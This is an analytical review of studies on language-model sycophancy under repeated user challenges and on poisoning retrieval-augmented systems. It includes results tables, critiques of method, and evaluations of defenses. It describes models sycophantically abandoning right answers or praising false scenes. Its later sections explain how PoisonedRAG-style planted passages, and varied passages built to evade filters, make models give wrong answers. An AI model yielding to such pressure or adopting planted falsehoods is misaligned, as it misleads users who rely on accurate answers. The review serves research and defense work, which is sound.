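The table compares the nine models with GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write a reasoning trace. The flip rates are calculated from the paper's counts. Cohen's d is the difference between a model's average consistency score and GPT-4o's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Model | First answer right | Average accuracy after challenges | Position-weighted consistency | Flip rate | Cohen's d |
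|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.795 | 4.8% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 1.780 | 5.7% | 0.31 |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 1.772 | 6.5% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 1.766 | 13.2% | 0.25 |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 1.797 | 14.2% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 1.755 | 16.1% | 0.21 |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 1.746 | 20.3% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 1.727 | 40.4% | 0.12 |
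| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 1.675 | 52.3% | not significant |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 91.3% | 1.693 | n/a | n/a |

Eight of the nine models had significantly higher consistency than GPT-4o, but the effects were small. DeepSeek-R1's result (p = 0.046) would not be significant after Holm's adjustment for nine tests. For most models, average accuracy after the challenges was higher than initial accuracy, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra rounds to recover from errors. The figures can't show this, because the follow-up rounds included only questions that the model first answered correctly.

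Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy and the highest flip rate. It abandoned 347 right answers at least once, though it later returned to many of them, and in 94 conversations its answer changed between right and wrong at least three times. Its higher accuracy explains only part of the flip rate, because a model that answers more questions correctly is also challenged on more hard ones. GPT-4o missed 153 questions in total, so at least 194 of the answers Claude abandoned were to questions that GPT-4o also answered correctly.

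The order of the messages may have affected these rankings. Grok-4.1's accuracy was 98.3% in round 5, 91.5% in round 6 and 98.3% in round 8. If each question had its own random message order, every round would contain a similar mix of messages, and accuracy would change smoothly. The sudden drop suggests that a model received the messages in the same order for all or most questions. In that case, the model's position-weighted consistency depends heavily on which message came first.

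Li and colleagues also sorted the failures into types. Four of the five types depend on which message came just before the flip.

| Type | Messages that define it | Flips | Flips per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Two expressions of doubt | 338 | 169 |
| Social conformity | Expert appeal, majority appeal, false agreement | 337 | 112 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Feeling misled, rudeness | 278 | 139 |
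| Suggestion hijacking | Suggested wrong answer | 155 | 155 |

The fifth type, reasoning fatigue, has 239 cases. Each model's count equals the number of its conversations in which the answer changed at least three times, so the category counts flips that the other four already include. The paper's figure of half of all failures for self-doubt and social conformity includes these duplicates. Without them, the two account for 61%, partly because five of the eight messages belong to them. Suggesting a wrong answer was the most or second most effective message for every model, and it looks like the rarest cause only when the counts aren't divided by the number of messages of each type. The expert appeal was the least effective message for most models.

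Models don't always yield more often to pushback that names a wrong answer than to pushback with no content. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B yielded least often to pushback with no content (10.7% and 0.8% of cases), but Llama 3.1 8B yielded to it in 38.6% of cases, slightly more than the 32.8% for a stated wrong opinion.

The nine-model study also tested a defense from *Firm or Fickle?* that adds the model's confidence scores to the conversation. With GPT-5.1, average accuracy was 98.3% to 98.4% with real scores, 98.9% with random ones and 98.5% with none. Li and colleagues suggest reasons why random scores did best, but the difference is probably noise. In their main experiment, the same model averaged 98.9% without the defense, so two runs without it differed by 0.4 points, as much as the runs with random scores and no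 scores.

### Traces that stay right while answers flip

GPT-4o is older than most of the nine models, so their better results may come from newer training rather than from reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, Qwen3-32B. Each conversation had nine rounds, with one question followed by eight challenges much like those above. They reshuffled the challenges for each question. They used 700 questions each from MT-Consistency, the MMLU-Pro exam questions and the GSM8K arithmetic problems.

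In every round, the researchers recorded whether the reasoning trace reached the right answer and whether the final answer was right. They use the term "unfaithful capitulation" for cases where the trace reaches the right answer but the model then gives a wrong one. In one example, the model had correctly located tonsillar tissue between two folds at the back of the mouth. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", the trace went through the options again and reached the same answer, but the model's reply gave a different one.

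The main measure is whether the trace was still right in the first round in which an initially right answer turned wrong.

| Questions | Reasoning | Flip rate | Trace right at first flip | Flips counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 67 |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 179 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 40 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 82 |
| MT-Consistency, options removed | On | 25.4% | 55.1% | n/a |
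| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 32.0% | 25 |

The flip rates are good evidence that reasoning helps Qwen3-32B keep right answers. The trace figures are less clear evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, because they are percentages of flips, and the model flipped far less often with reasoning on. Out of every 100 initially right answers on MT-Consistency, reasoning reduced the flips with a wrong trace from about 26 to 6, while flips with a right trace rose only from about 4 to 6. The share of flips with a right trace therefore grew mostly because there were fewer flips with a wrong one.

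Turning reasoning off also changes what the researchers can measure. Without a separate trace, the judge presumably read the reasoning in the visible reply, and a final answer is likely to agree with the text just before it. Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its reasoning inside the reply, gave similar results to Qwen with reasoning off, at 19% and 22%. GPT-OSS-20B has a separate trace, which was right in 86% and 53% of flips. But Gemma and GPT-OSS produced only 9 to 21 flips per set of questions, too few for a precise comparison. Even Qwen's 50.7% has a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 62%, and an earlier version of the test, with a fixed order of challenges and another judge, gave 69%.

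A second instance of Qwen3-32B identified the conclusion of each trace without seeing the question or the correct answer. To check its verdicts, the researchers gave GPT-4o 260 traces, including 100 in which the conclusion Qwen identified was correct but the final answer was wrong. GPT-4o found the same conclusion in 86 of the 100, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. Requiring both judges to agree would probably lower the 50.7% to about 43%. Both judges saw traces cut to 6,000 characters, so if the cut removed the end of a long trace, neither could have noticed that the conclusion changed late.

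The pattern may not hold in other settings. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, reports that Grok-4.2-Reasoning yielded in about 37% of single-turn cases, whether scored on its reasoning or its answers. Equal totals could hide cases where the model yielded in only its reasoning or only its answer, but the totals would normally differ if correct reasoning had often been followed by a wrong answer.

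### How the right letter can be favored and the wrong one given

To find where the answer went wrong, Li and colleagues measured Qwen's probabilities for the answer letters directly after the trace, as if the model were about to answer. The paper describes a probe of 12,600 responses, but the relevant result comes from 80 in which the trace was right and the answer was wrong. In 67 of those 80 (84%), the right letter was the most probable, and its average probability over all 80 was 0.82. The researchers conclude that something between the end of the trace and the answer overrides the correct letter.

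But a language model draws each token directly from its probabilities, so no later step could override them. If the text before the letter was identical in the probe and the real reply, a wrong letter means that sampling picked a less likely option. With a probability of 0.82 on the right letter, this would happen about 18% of the time, and the researchers selected the 80 responses because the answers were wrong. The paper mentions random seeds for decoding, which suggests that they sampled the replies.

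The other possible explanation is that the text before the answer letter differed between the probe and the model's actual reply. After the trace, the model writes a reply to the user, and a few words of apology or a mention of the user's suggestion could raise the probability of a wrong letter before the model reaches it. A probe placed directly after the trace would miss this effect. The researchers tried four lead-in phrases, including one that the model had generated itself, and the right letter was the most probable in 84% to 91% of cases. This rules out an odd choice of phrase as the explanation, but the probe may still have differed from the particular reply that went wrong.

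In 197 responses, the trace was wrong but the answer was right, which makes a one-sided explanation less likely. The probe favored the right letter in only 1.5% of these responses, so it mostly follows the trace, and the reply can depart from the trace in either direction. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to the user's wrong letter causes the failures, but they did not measure attention. A direct test would generate many new replies from each saved trace. If about 18% were wrong, sampling would be enough to explain the failures, but if most were wrong, the cause would lie in how the model writes the reply.

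The researchers then tried to repair answers that disagreed with the trace by having the model write a new answer to match it. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13% of the affected answers and damaged 56%, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19%, damaged 35% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It had almost no effect on GSM8K. The researchers' explanation is that a trace written under pressure also contains the user's wrong option, which the model can copy into the new answer. Another likely reason is that the answer was often right and the trace wrong, so rewriting the answer to match the trace made it wrong.

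### Nudging models with their own falsehoods

Most of these experiments need questions with known answers. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement with a method called HAUNT, which checks whether a model contradicts itself. The model first writes two true and two false statements about a film or novel. It then judges each statement without seeing the labels. Finally, a user tells the model that the scenes described in the two false statements are favorites. A consistent model should point out that the scenes don't exist.

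The researchers used 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. In the second step, the five models correctly judged between 92% and 99% of their own statements about films, excluding "I don't know" responses. They differed much more in conversation. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted its own false scenes 64.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5 and 11.2% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 accepted very few. Gemini and DeepSeek often praised the user's choice and explained why the scene was so powerful. For the conference version, Dutta, Dutta and colleagues (2026) added six open models, which did significantly worse.

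As in the experiments with false premises, these failures show that a model can reject a statement when judging it and accept it in conversation, but they don't always show that the conversation caused an error. Nobody checked the whole set of statements against the films, so a scene counted as false may actually be in the film, and a model that accepts it may be correcting its earlier mistake.

The final step has no true scenes for comparison either, so a model could do well by denying everything. Another experiment in the paper did include true scenes. The researchers asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, then insisted that there was one. About 12% of the films do mention Hitler. Claude Opus 4 wrongly confirmed a scene in about 7% of the other films, and GPT-5 did so in about 65%. But Claude also confirmed only 30% of the real references, compared with 89% for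 GPT-5. Claude confirmed real references more often than imaginary ones by about 23 percentage points, and GPT-5 by about 24, so Claude was far more reluctant to agree but no better at telling the two apart.

### Persuasion over several turns

A more determined user might add arguments. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-4o write persuasive messages for false answers to yes/no questions, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each of up to four messages, they asked the tested model for a yes or no in a separate prompt, and kept this exchange out of the conversation. Some messages contained invented statistics, which a model that can't check them may treat as evidence, so yielding to such messages isn't purely sycophancy.

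Robustness is the share of answers that the messages did not turn from right to wrong. The table gives robustness on questions about general knowledge (BoolQ) and medical research (PubMedQA). It also shows the PubMedQA results when the model had to state its confidence from 0 to 5 as well.

| Model | BoolQ | PubMedQA | PubMedQA, stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 43.3% |
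| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. No tactic worked on all of them. An appeal to authority raised Mistral's robustness on BoolQ from 8.9% to 27.4%, while telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its robustness from 84.0% to 64.5%.

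Huang and colleagues conclude that asking for confidence makes models easier to persuade. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. If the request had no effect and each combination were a coin toss, at least 12 would fall about 12% of the time. But the effect depends on the model. Qwen 2.5 72B's robustness fell by 6 to 25 points in every condition, while Mistral's rose by 36 points on BoolQ. Many of the largest changes occurred on the third dataset, where models judge whether posts are hateful and there is often no objectively right answer.

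When models were told to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments, GPT-4o-mini's average robustness rose from 60% to 95%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's rose only from 39% to 42%. Training on examples of failing to resist persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness to 98.6% but made almost no difference to Llama 3.3 70B's. The researchers checked that the trained models could still answer questions, but did not check whether they would still accept a valid correction.

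Such side effects also occur in the newest models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic in longer conversations. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also produced significantly more cold or paternalistic replies in seven. These scores rate whole replies, so they don't show how often a right answer became wrong.

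### Separating yielding from instability and self-correction

When a model abandons a right answer after a challenge, it may have yielded to the pressure or changed its answer by chance. The nine-model study cannot distinguish the two because it has no unpressured conversations for comparison. Even a 1% risk of error per round without any pressure would flip about 8% of right answers at least once over eight independent rounds. That exceeds the flip rates of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.1 and Grok-3, so these models may hardly have yielded at all.

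For comparison, the researcher repeats the conversation and asks for the answer again without expressing doubt. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which uses questions about whether an action was wrong, describes a strict version of this control. Every conversation contains the same first answer and the same final request, and the control leaves out the line that applies pressure.

The other missing control is questions that the model first answered wrongly. A model that changes a right answer when challenged may be just as likely to change a wrong one, in which case the challenge can be useful.

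| Second message | Right to wrong (of 800) | Wrong to right (of 200) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral re-ask | 24 | 20 | −0.4 points |
| Challenge without evidence | 80 | 50 | −3.0 points |

About 24 of the 80 losses are due to instability, since a neutral request also produces about 24. The challenge adds 56 losses and 30 repairs. Some repairs may be luck, because a model that replaces a wrong answer with a random choice from the other three options will be right a third of the time. Evidence of self-correction would require more than a third of the changed wrong answers to become right.

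In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and measured changes from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right. The length of the reply made a large difference. The table shows results for three of the models on MMLU.

| Model | Longest reply | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
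| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

With long replies, the Qwen models corrected 43% of their wrong answers. Switching answers at random can't explain this, since it would correct at most a third even if the models changed every wrong answer. OLMo corrected 34%, which is close to that limit, and neither of its changes in accuracy is statistically significant.

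Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge helps. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

and accuracy rises only if a is below c/(c + k). Accurate models have little to gain. A model that starts at 95% and corrects half of its errors loses accuracy overall if it abandons more than about 2.6% of its right answers.

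Lee's experiment has no control in which the models are asked again neutrally, without a challenge. This matters because the models gave their first answers without any reasoning, but after the challenge they could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again. The improvement might come entirely from the chance to reason, in which case a polite request to think it through would have worked as well.

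*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) did include re-asking, along with agreement, a challenge that offered no alternative answer, and a message that supplied an answer, all on questions about short facts. Re-asking and agreement corrected almost no errors, while supplying the correct answer corrected at least four times as many. The challenge made some right answers wrong and, unlike the challenge in Lee's experiment, corrected few wrong ones. The tasks probably explain the difference, because reasoning can help a model choose among listed options but cannot supply a fact it never learned. In one test, 81 answers from Qwen2.5-7B were still wrong after the first re-ask. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none.

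Tran's main re-ask wasn't fully neutral, because it told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. This probably makes the model look more stable than it is, so subtracting the re-ask result from the effect of a challenge would overstate how much the model yields to the challenge. Tran also tested a shorter request, "Again, briefly", which is closer to a neutral control.

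## Experiments that corrupt the documents a model reads

A false statement can also reach a model without the user writing it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads documents retrieved from a collection, so anyone who can add or edit documents there controls part of what the model reads. The user's question may contain nothing false, and the user may never see the document behind the answer.

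### Retrieval and adoption

A corrupted document does harm only if the search component retrieves it and the model adopts its claim. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard system, in which a program turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, scores how similar each document is to the question, and passes the few highest-scoring documents to the model. A planted document therefore has to outscore most of the genuine ones before the model reads it.

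If R stands for retrieval and A for adoption, the overall rate is

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(R) \times P(A \mid R)$$

Suppose someone plants one false page for each of 1,000 questions. The search component retrieves the page for 600 of them, and the model gives the page's false answer to 300 of those 600. The attack success rate over all questions is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Researchers who paste the page directly into the model's input would measure about 50%, because they skip the search. In a larger collection where the search retrieved only 20 of the pages, the same 50% would mean wrong answers to 1% of questions. Researchers also need to test the model without the planted pages, because it may give some of these wrong answers anyway.

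Text that ranks well in a search isn't always the most effective at misleading a model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) measured retrieval and overall success separately for several attacks. Two older attacks, including PoisonedRAG, often got their documents retrieved more reliably than the paper's new attack did. But the new attack had the highest success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tied in the other. Its lead over the best competitor was at most 11 percentage points, and each figure comes from a single run.

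### PoisonedRAG and its successors

Zou and colleagues introduced the PoisonedRAG attack in 2024. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few passages to the collection the model searches. One part of each passage gets it retrieved, and another part supports the wrong answer. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) reports that the attack's original success rates exceeded 90%.

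Small open models are still about as vulnerable if nothing filters the documents. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted five passages for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. The search component retrieved five passages per question. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the response contained the wrong answer and not the right one for 90% of questions with a Llama model, 91% with Qwen and 89% with Mistral.

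Two comparison attacks show that for an attack to work, the search component must retrieve the passage and the model must accept what it says. Passages optimized only for retrieval succeeded on 2% of the HotpotQA questions with Llama. False passages not adapted to the search component succeeded on 88%, almost as many as PoisonedRAG, so the search must have found them easily. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the same kind of passage succeeded on only 38%. Another attack reached 72% on those questions with the same model, so many of the unadapted passages probably never reached the model.

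Stronger models adopt the false answers less often. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested PoisonedRAG with five planted documents among ten retrieved. Across three question sets, the attack succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions with Llama 2 13B (2023), but on 23% to 40% with GPT-4o (2024). *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five poisoning attacks on four inexpensive and four frontier models, and all five were less successful on the frontier models. The success rate of one attack, which relies on invented authorities, fell from 73.9% to 49.3%. Newer models were not always more resistant, however. The paper's own single-document attack succeeded on 52.3% of questions with GPT-4o, 69.3% with GPT-5.2 and 39.7% with GPT-5.5.

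Some of these rates are too high because of how researchers count successes. Jiao and colleagues look for the wrong answer anywhere in the response, so a response that mentions it only to reject it counts as a successful attack. On HotpotQA, 30% of GPT-4o's responses contained the wrong answer and 73% contained the right one, so at least 3% contained both. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, directly compared how often responses mention the wrong answer with how often they endorse it, using Llama 3 8B and one PoisonedRAG passage per question. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses on HotpotQA, but a judge model classified 35 as endorsing it and 9 as uncertain.

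### Clean, misleading and mixed passages

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested whether false documents displace knowledge that a model already has. Models first answered 100 questions about common misconceptions without any documents. For each model, the analysis kept only the questions it had answered correctly. The model then answered those questions again with three passages, which were either Wikipedia excerpts or false explanations written by Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

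| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One false, two clean | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two false, one clean | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In one example, the model correctly answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but it answered 97 billion when given two or three false passages.

Clean passages overturned more than a third of each model's right answers, so false information doesn't account for most of GPT-4o's 56.8%. GPT-4o started with 74 right answers and lost 28 with clean passages and 42 with false ones, a difference of 14 answers, or 19 percentage points. The paper reports 49 right answers for Llama, but the percentages fit 48, of which Llama lost 20 with clean passages and 27 with false ones. When one of three passages was false, each model lost only three more answers than with clean passages,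 which could easily be variation between runs.

Poor excerpts may explain some of the high losses with clean passages. A program selected the excerpts by searching for the question together with the correct answer, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some contained noise or incomplete evidence. Some of the original right answers may also have been lucky guesses. A better control would use passages checked by a person, or the false passages with only the error corrected.

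### RAGStress

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published RAGStress, a much larger test. It models the errors that document collections accumulate without any attacker, such as outdated facts, misread digits and conflicting entries. For each of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, a language model wrote one clean reference article and twelve corrupted versions. Five models answered 700 of the questions, with the search limited to one kind of document at a time. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over three levels of severity for each type of corruption.

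| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic sentences added | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Numbers mistyped | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
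| Contradiction added | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Right answer replaced | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

The off-topic sentences are a good control for the contradictions because, in both conditions, the corrupting model left the correct answer in the article and added text at the end. Off-topic text lowered Qwen's accuracy by one point, while a statement that a different answer was correct lowered it by 58 points. The content of the added text must therefore account for nearly all of the 58-point drop.

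Other kinds of ordinary degradation are harder to compare. The condition without documents shows what happens when a relevant document is missing. The paper uses the replaced answers to represent stale documents, so it has no separate condition for them. An outdated article and a planted one can contain the same wrong answer, in which case the model would read the same text. The paper also doesn't test entirely irrelevant documents. One part of it describes the off-topic condition as replacing the article's content, but according to the appendix, the correct answer stays in place. Only the appendix's description fits the accuracies of 94% to 99%.

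The size of the loss depends on the baseline. When the right answer was replaced, Llama lost 71 points compared with clean documents, the most of any model. Clean documents had raised its score by 56 points, so it lost only 15 compared with no documents. By that second measure, Qwen lost 53 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4. A company deciding whether to correct its documents needs the comparison with clean documents, while one deciding whether to use retrieval at all needs the comparison with no documents.

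Yang and colleagues also conclude that a model's accuracy without documents doesn't predict its resistance to corrupted ones. They base this mainly on Opus, which resisted far better than Qwen despite scoring lower without documents. But Opus's score without documents is doubtful. It is 8 points below that of Claude Sonnet 4, an older and smaller model, and the scoring program takes the first letter from A to D in the response as the answer, so it could mistake a letter in an explanation for the answer. If Opus actually knew more than Qwen, comparing the two would no longer support the conclusion.

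About 79% of the documents retrieved in the mixed condition were corrupted, but only three of the thirteen versions of each article omit the correct answer, which they replace with a false one. Three others contain both the correct answer and a statement contradicting it. The models usually had several statements of the correct answer to weigh against the false ones, so their accuracy of 75% to 95% doesn't show how they would perform if most documents gave the same false answer.

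### Health questions

RAGStress articles resemble entries in an answer key, unlike the ordinary web pages people find when they search for health advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) used web pages that expert assessors had labeled as helpful or harmful. Its 49 questions asked whether a treatment works, 22 of them about COVID-19 and 27 about other conditions. A judge model marked each answer as correct if it agreed with the medical consensus.

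The researchers gave each of six models one document at a time. Besides the helpful and harmful pages, they used six types of machine-written misinformation. Two types reworded existing harmful pages, one reversed the facts in a helpful page, and two imitated examples of harmful pages. For the sixth, called "Liar", a model wrote a page from scratch to support the wrong conclusion. The researchers skipped the search step, so the results measure only adoption.

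For the 27 questions about other conditions, asked in neutral wording, two of the models agreed with the consensus as follows.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |

The machine-written pages did even more damage. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this study, reports that pages written from scratch could reduce agreement to nearly zero. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that ignored the page and guessed would be right about half the time. Agreement near zero therefore means the model followed the page almost every time. Real harmful pages probably did less damage because people write them for many purposes, and some may state the false conclusion only in passing.

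The percentages are less certain than the paper's error margins suggest. The researchers tested 175 harmful pages, but these cover only 27 questions, and a model misled by one page about zinc supplements is likely to be misled by another. The standard deviation for GPT-4.1 with harmful pages, 3.7 points, is what 175 independent answers would produce. A drop from 89% to 38% would still be clear with a wider margin, but the small difference between the two models might not be.

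Amirshahi and colleagues also asked each question in a version that leaned toward the truth and one that leaned against it. A version that leaned against the truth might attribute a false claim to the user's doctor and ask how the treatment works. Without documents, this wording lowered GPT-4.1's agreement from 88.9% to 66.7%, a difference of six questions. A helpful page largely removed this effect, leaving agreement at 93.0% for GPT-4.1 and 98.7% for GPT-5. With a harmful page, wording that leaned toward the truth raised GPT-4.1's agreement from 37.7% to only 50.9%.

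Models resisted misinformation better on the COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, though the training text probably also contained unusually many corrections of false claims about COVID-19.

Because real systems usually retrieve several documents, the researchers also tested pairs of one helpful and one misleading page, and sets of ten excerpts with eight of one kind and two of the other. Amirshahi reports that even one helpful document in an otherwise adversarial set substantially improved agreement. In the 2025 paper, these tests used only GPT-4.1. A second study in the thesis had five models check claims about COVID-19 and news rumors, and the models frequently reversed their verdicts when the evidence took the opposite side. When documents conflicted, their order also affected the verdict.

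Yigit-Sert's results and the mixed condition in RAGStress also suggest that false documents do less harm when accurate ones accompany them. Dahal and Xiong's 35% endorsement rate with a single planted passage seems to contradict this, but their system used a real search, so the other four passages may not have contained the answer, particularly on HotpotQA, where one passage often supplies only half of it. Accurate documents may offer less protection when they don't address the question.

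### When following a document is a mistake

The purpose of retrieval is to change a model's answers. If a museum has moved its closing time from six to five, a model will answer correctly if it relies on the museum's new page rather than on its training. A model that never let documents override its memory would be immune to all of these attacks, but it would give the old closing time. Some tests even count repeating a false document as the right answer, as FaithEval did in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues. An error caused by a corrupted document can therefore be a reasonable response to bad evidence.

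Whether it is reasonable for a model to rely on a corrupted document depends mostly on what other information it has. An employee who asks about the company's travel allowance needs the figure in the company's document, and the model cannot tell that someone changed it, so the fault lies with whoever controls the documents. Relying on the document is less reasonable when the model reliably gives a different answer without it, or when two retrieved documents disagree. The model could then report the conflict, but multiple-choice scoring gives no credit for doing so.

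In a rough comparison based on RAGStress percentages, Qwen3-32B seems to have followed the documents in most cases, whether or not it knew the answer. It missed 16.9% of the questions without documents and none with clean documents, so it took the document's answer every time it lacked the right one. Its accuracy fell from 83.1% without documents to 29.9% with documents that contained a wrong answer, so it abandoned at least 64% of the answers it had given correctly from memory.

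Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to what a user would want. With clean documents, it correctly answered nearly all the questions it had missed without them, while false documents lowered its accuracy only from 78.6% to 74.7%. If the questions it got right with false documents were all ones it had also got right without documents, it kept about 95% of its original correct answers. The 78.6% score is probably too low, in which case it kept a smaller share.

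This comparison is uneven because it uses clean documents for the questions a model missed and false documents for the ones it knew. A fairer test would use the same false documents for both groups and count how often the model adopts the wrong answer they contain. Accuracy can't show this for questions the model already missed, since replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged. Accuracy therefore understates the influence of false documents on weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 42% of the questions correctly to begin with.

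### Defenses and their costs

Defenses can act on the search, on the retrieved documents or on the way the model uses them. GuardRAG, proposed by Jiao and colleagues, removes suspicious documents before the model reads them. It is based on the idea that passages written to support the same false answer resemble each other more than genuine ones do. The system retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters of similar text. It then scores every cluster of three or more documents by how relevant, large and tightly packed it is, and removes the highest-scoring cluster.

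GuardRAG lowered the success rate of PoisonedRAG attacks that used five planted documents. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 40% to zero on Natural Questions and from 23% to 2% on MS MARCO, another set of search queries. For Llama 2 13B, the rates fell from 77–87% to 2–8%.

GuardRAG can remove harmless documents when several of them agree. Accuracy with the defense was 90% on clean documents but fell to 72% when the researchers used harmless passages that paraphrased one another, and the defense removed more than a third of the harmless documents. Independent news reports of the same event could be similar in the same way, so a filter of this kind may discard an answer because it is well supported.

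An older defense, TrustRAG from 2025, combines clustering with a step in which the model resolves conflicts between the documents and its own knowledge. Dahal and Xiong tested it by generating four answers to every question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned documents and defense on or off. With one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 HotpotQA responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60. The researchers read all 40 changed responses and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. By the judge model's count, TrustRAG reduced endorsements of the attacker's answer from 35 to 11.

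TrustRAG also changed answers when no documents had been poisoned. It raised the number of responses containing the attacker's chosen answer by 12 per 100 on HotpotQA and 9 per 100 on Natural Questions. Some of these responses may again only mention that answer rather than give it as their own, but a test that used only poisoned documents would not reveal them.

Dahal and Xiong also tried an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, which raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. In experiments by Omar and colleagues, a cautionary prompt instead reduced endorsement of invented clinical details, so developers can't assume that such an instruction helps in a new setting.

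Attackers can try to avoid filters by making their passages less alike. *Divide and Doubt* proposes an attack that gives each passage a different style and supporting argument, and uses one passage to cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. The table compares the attack's results with PoisonedRAG's on HotpotQA, averaged over the three open models.

| System | PoisonedRAG | Varied passages |
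|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 63% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |

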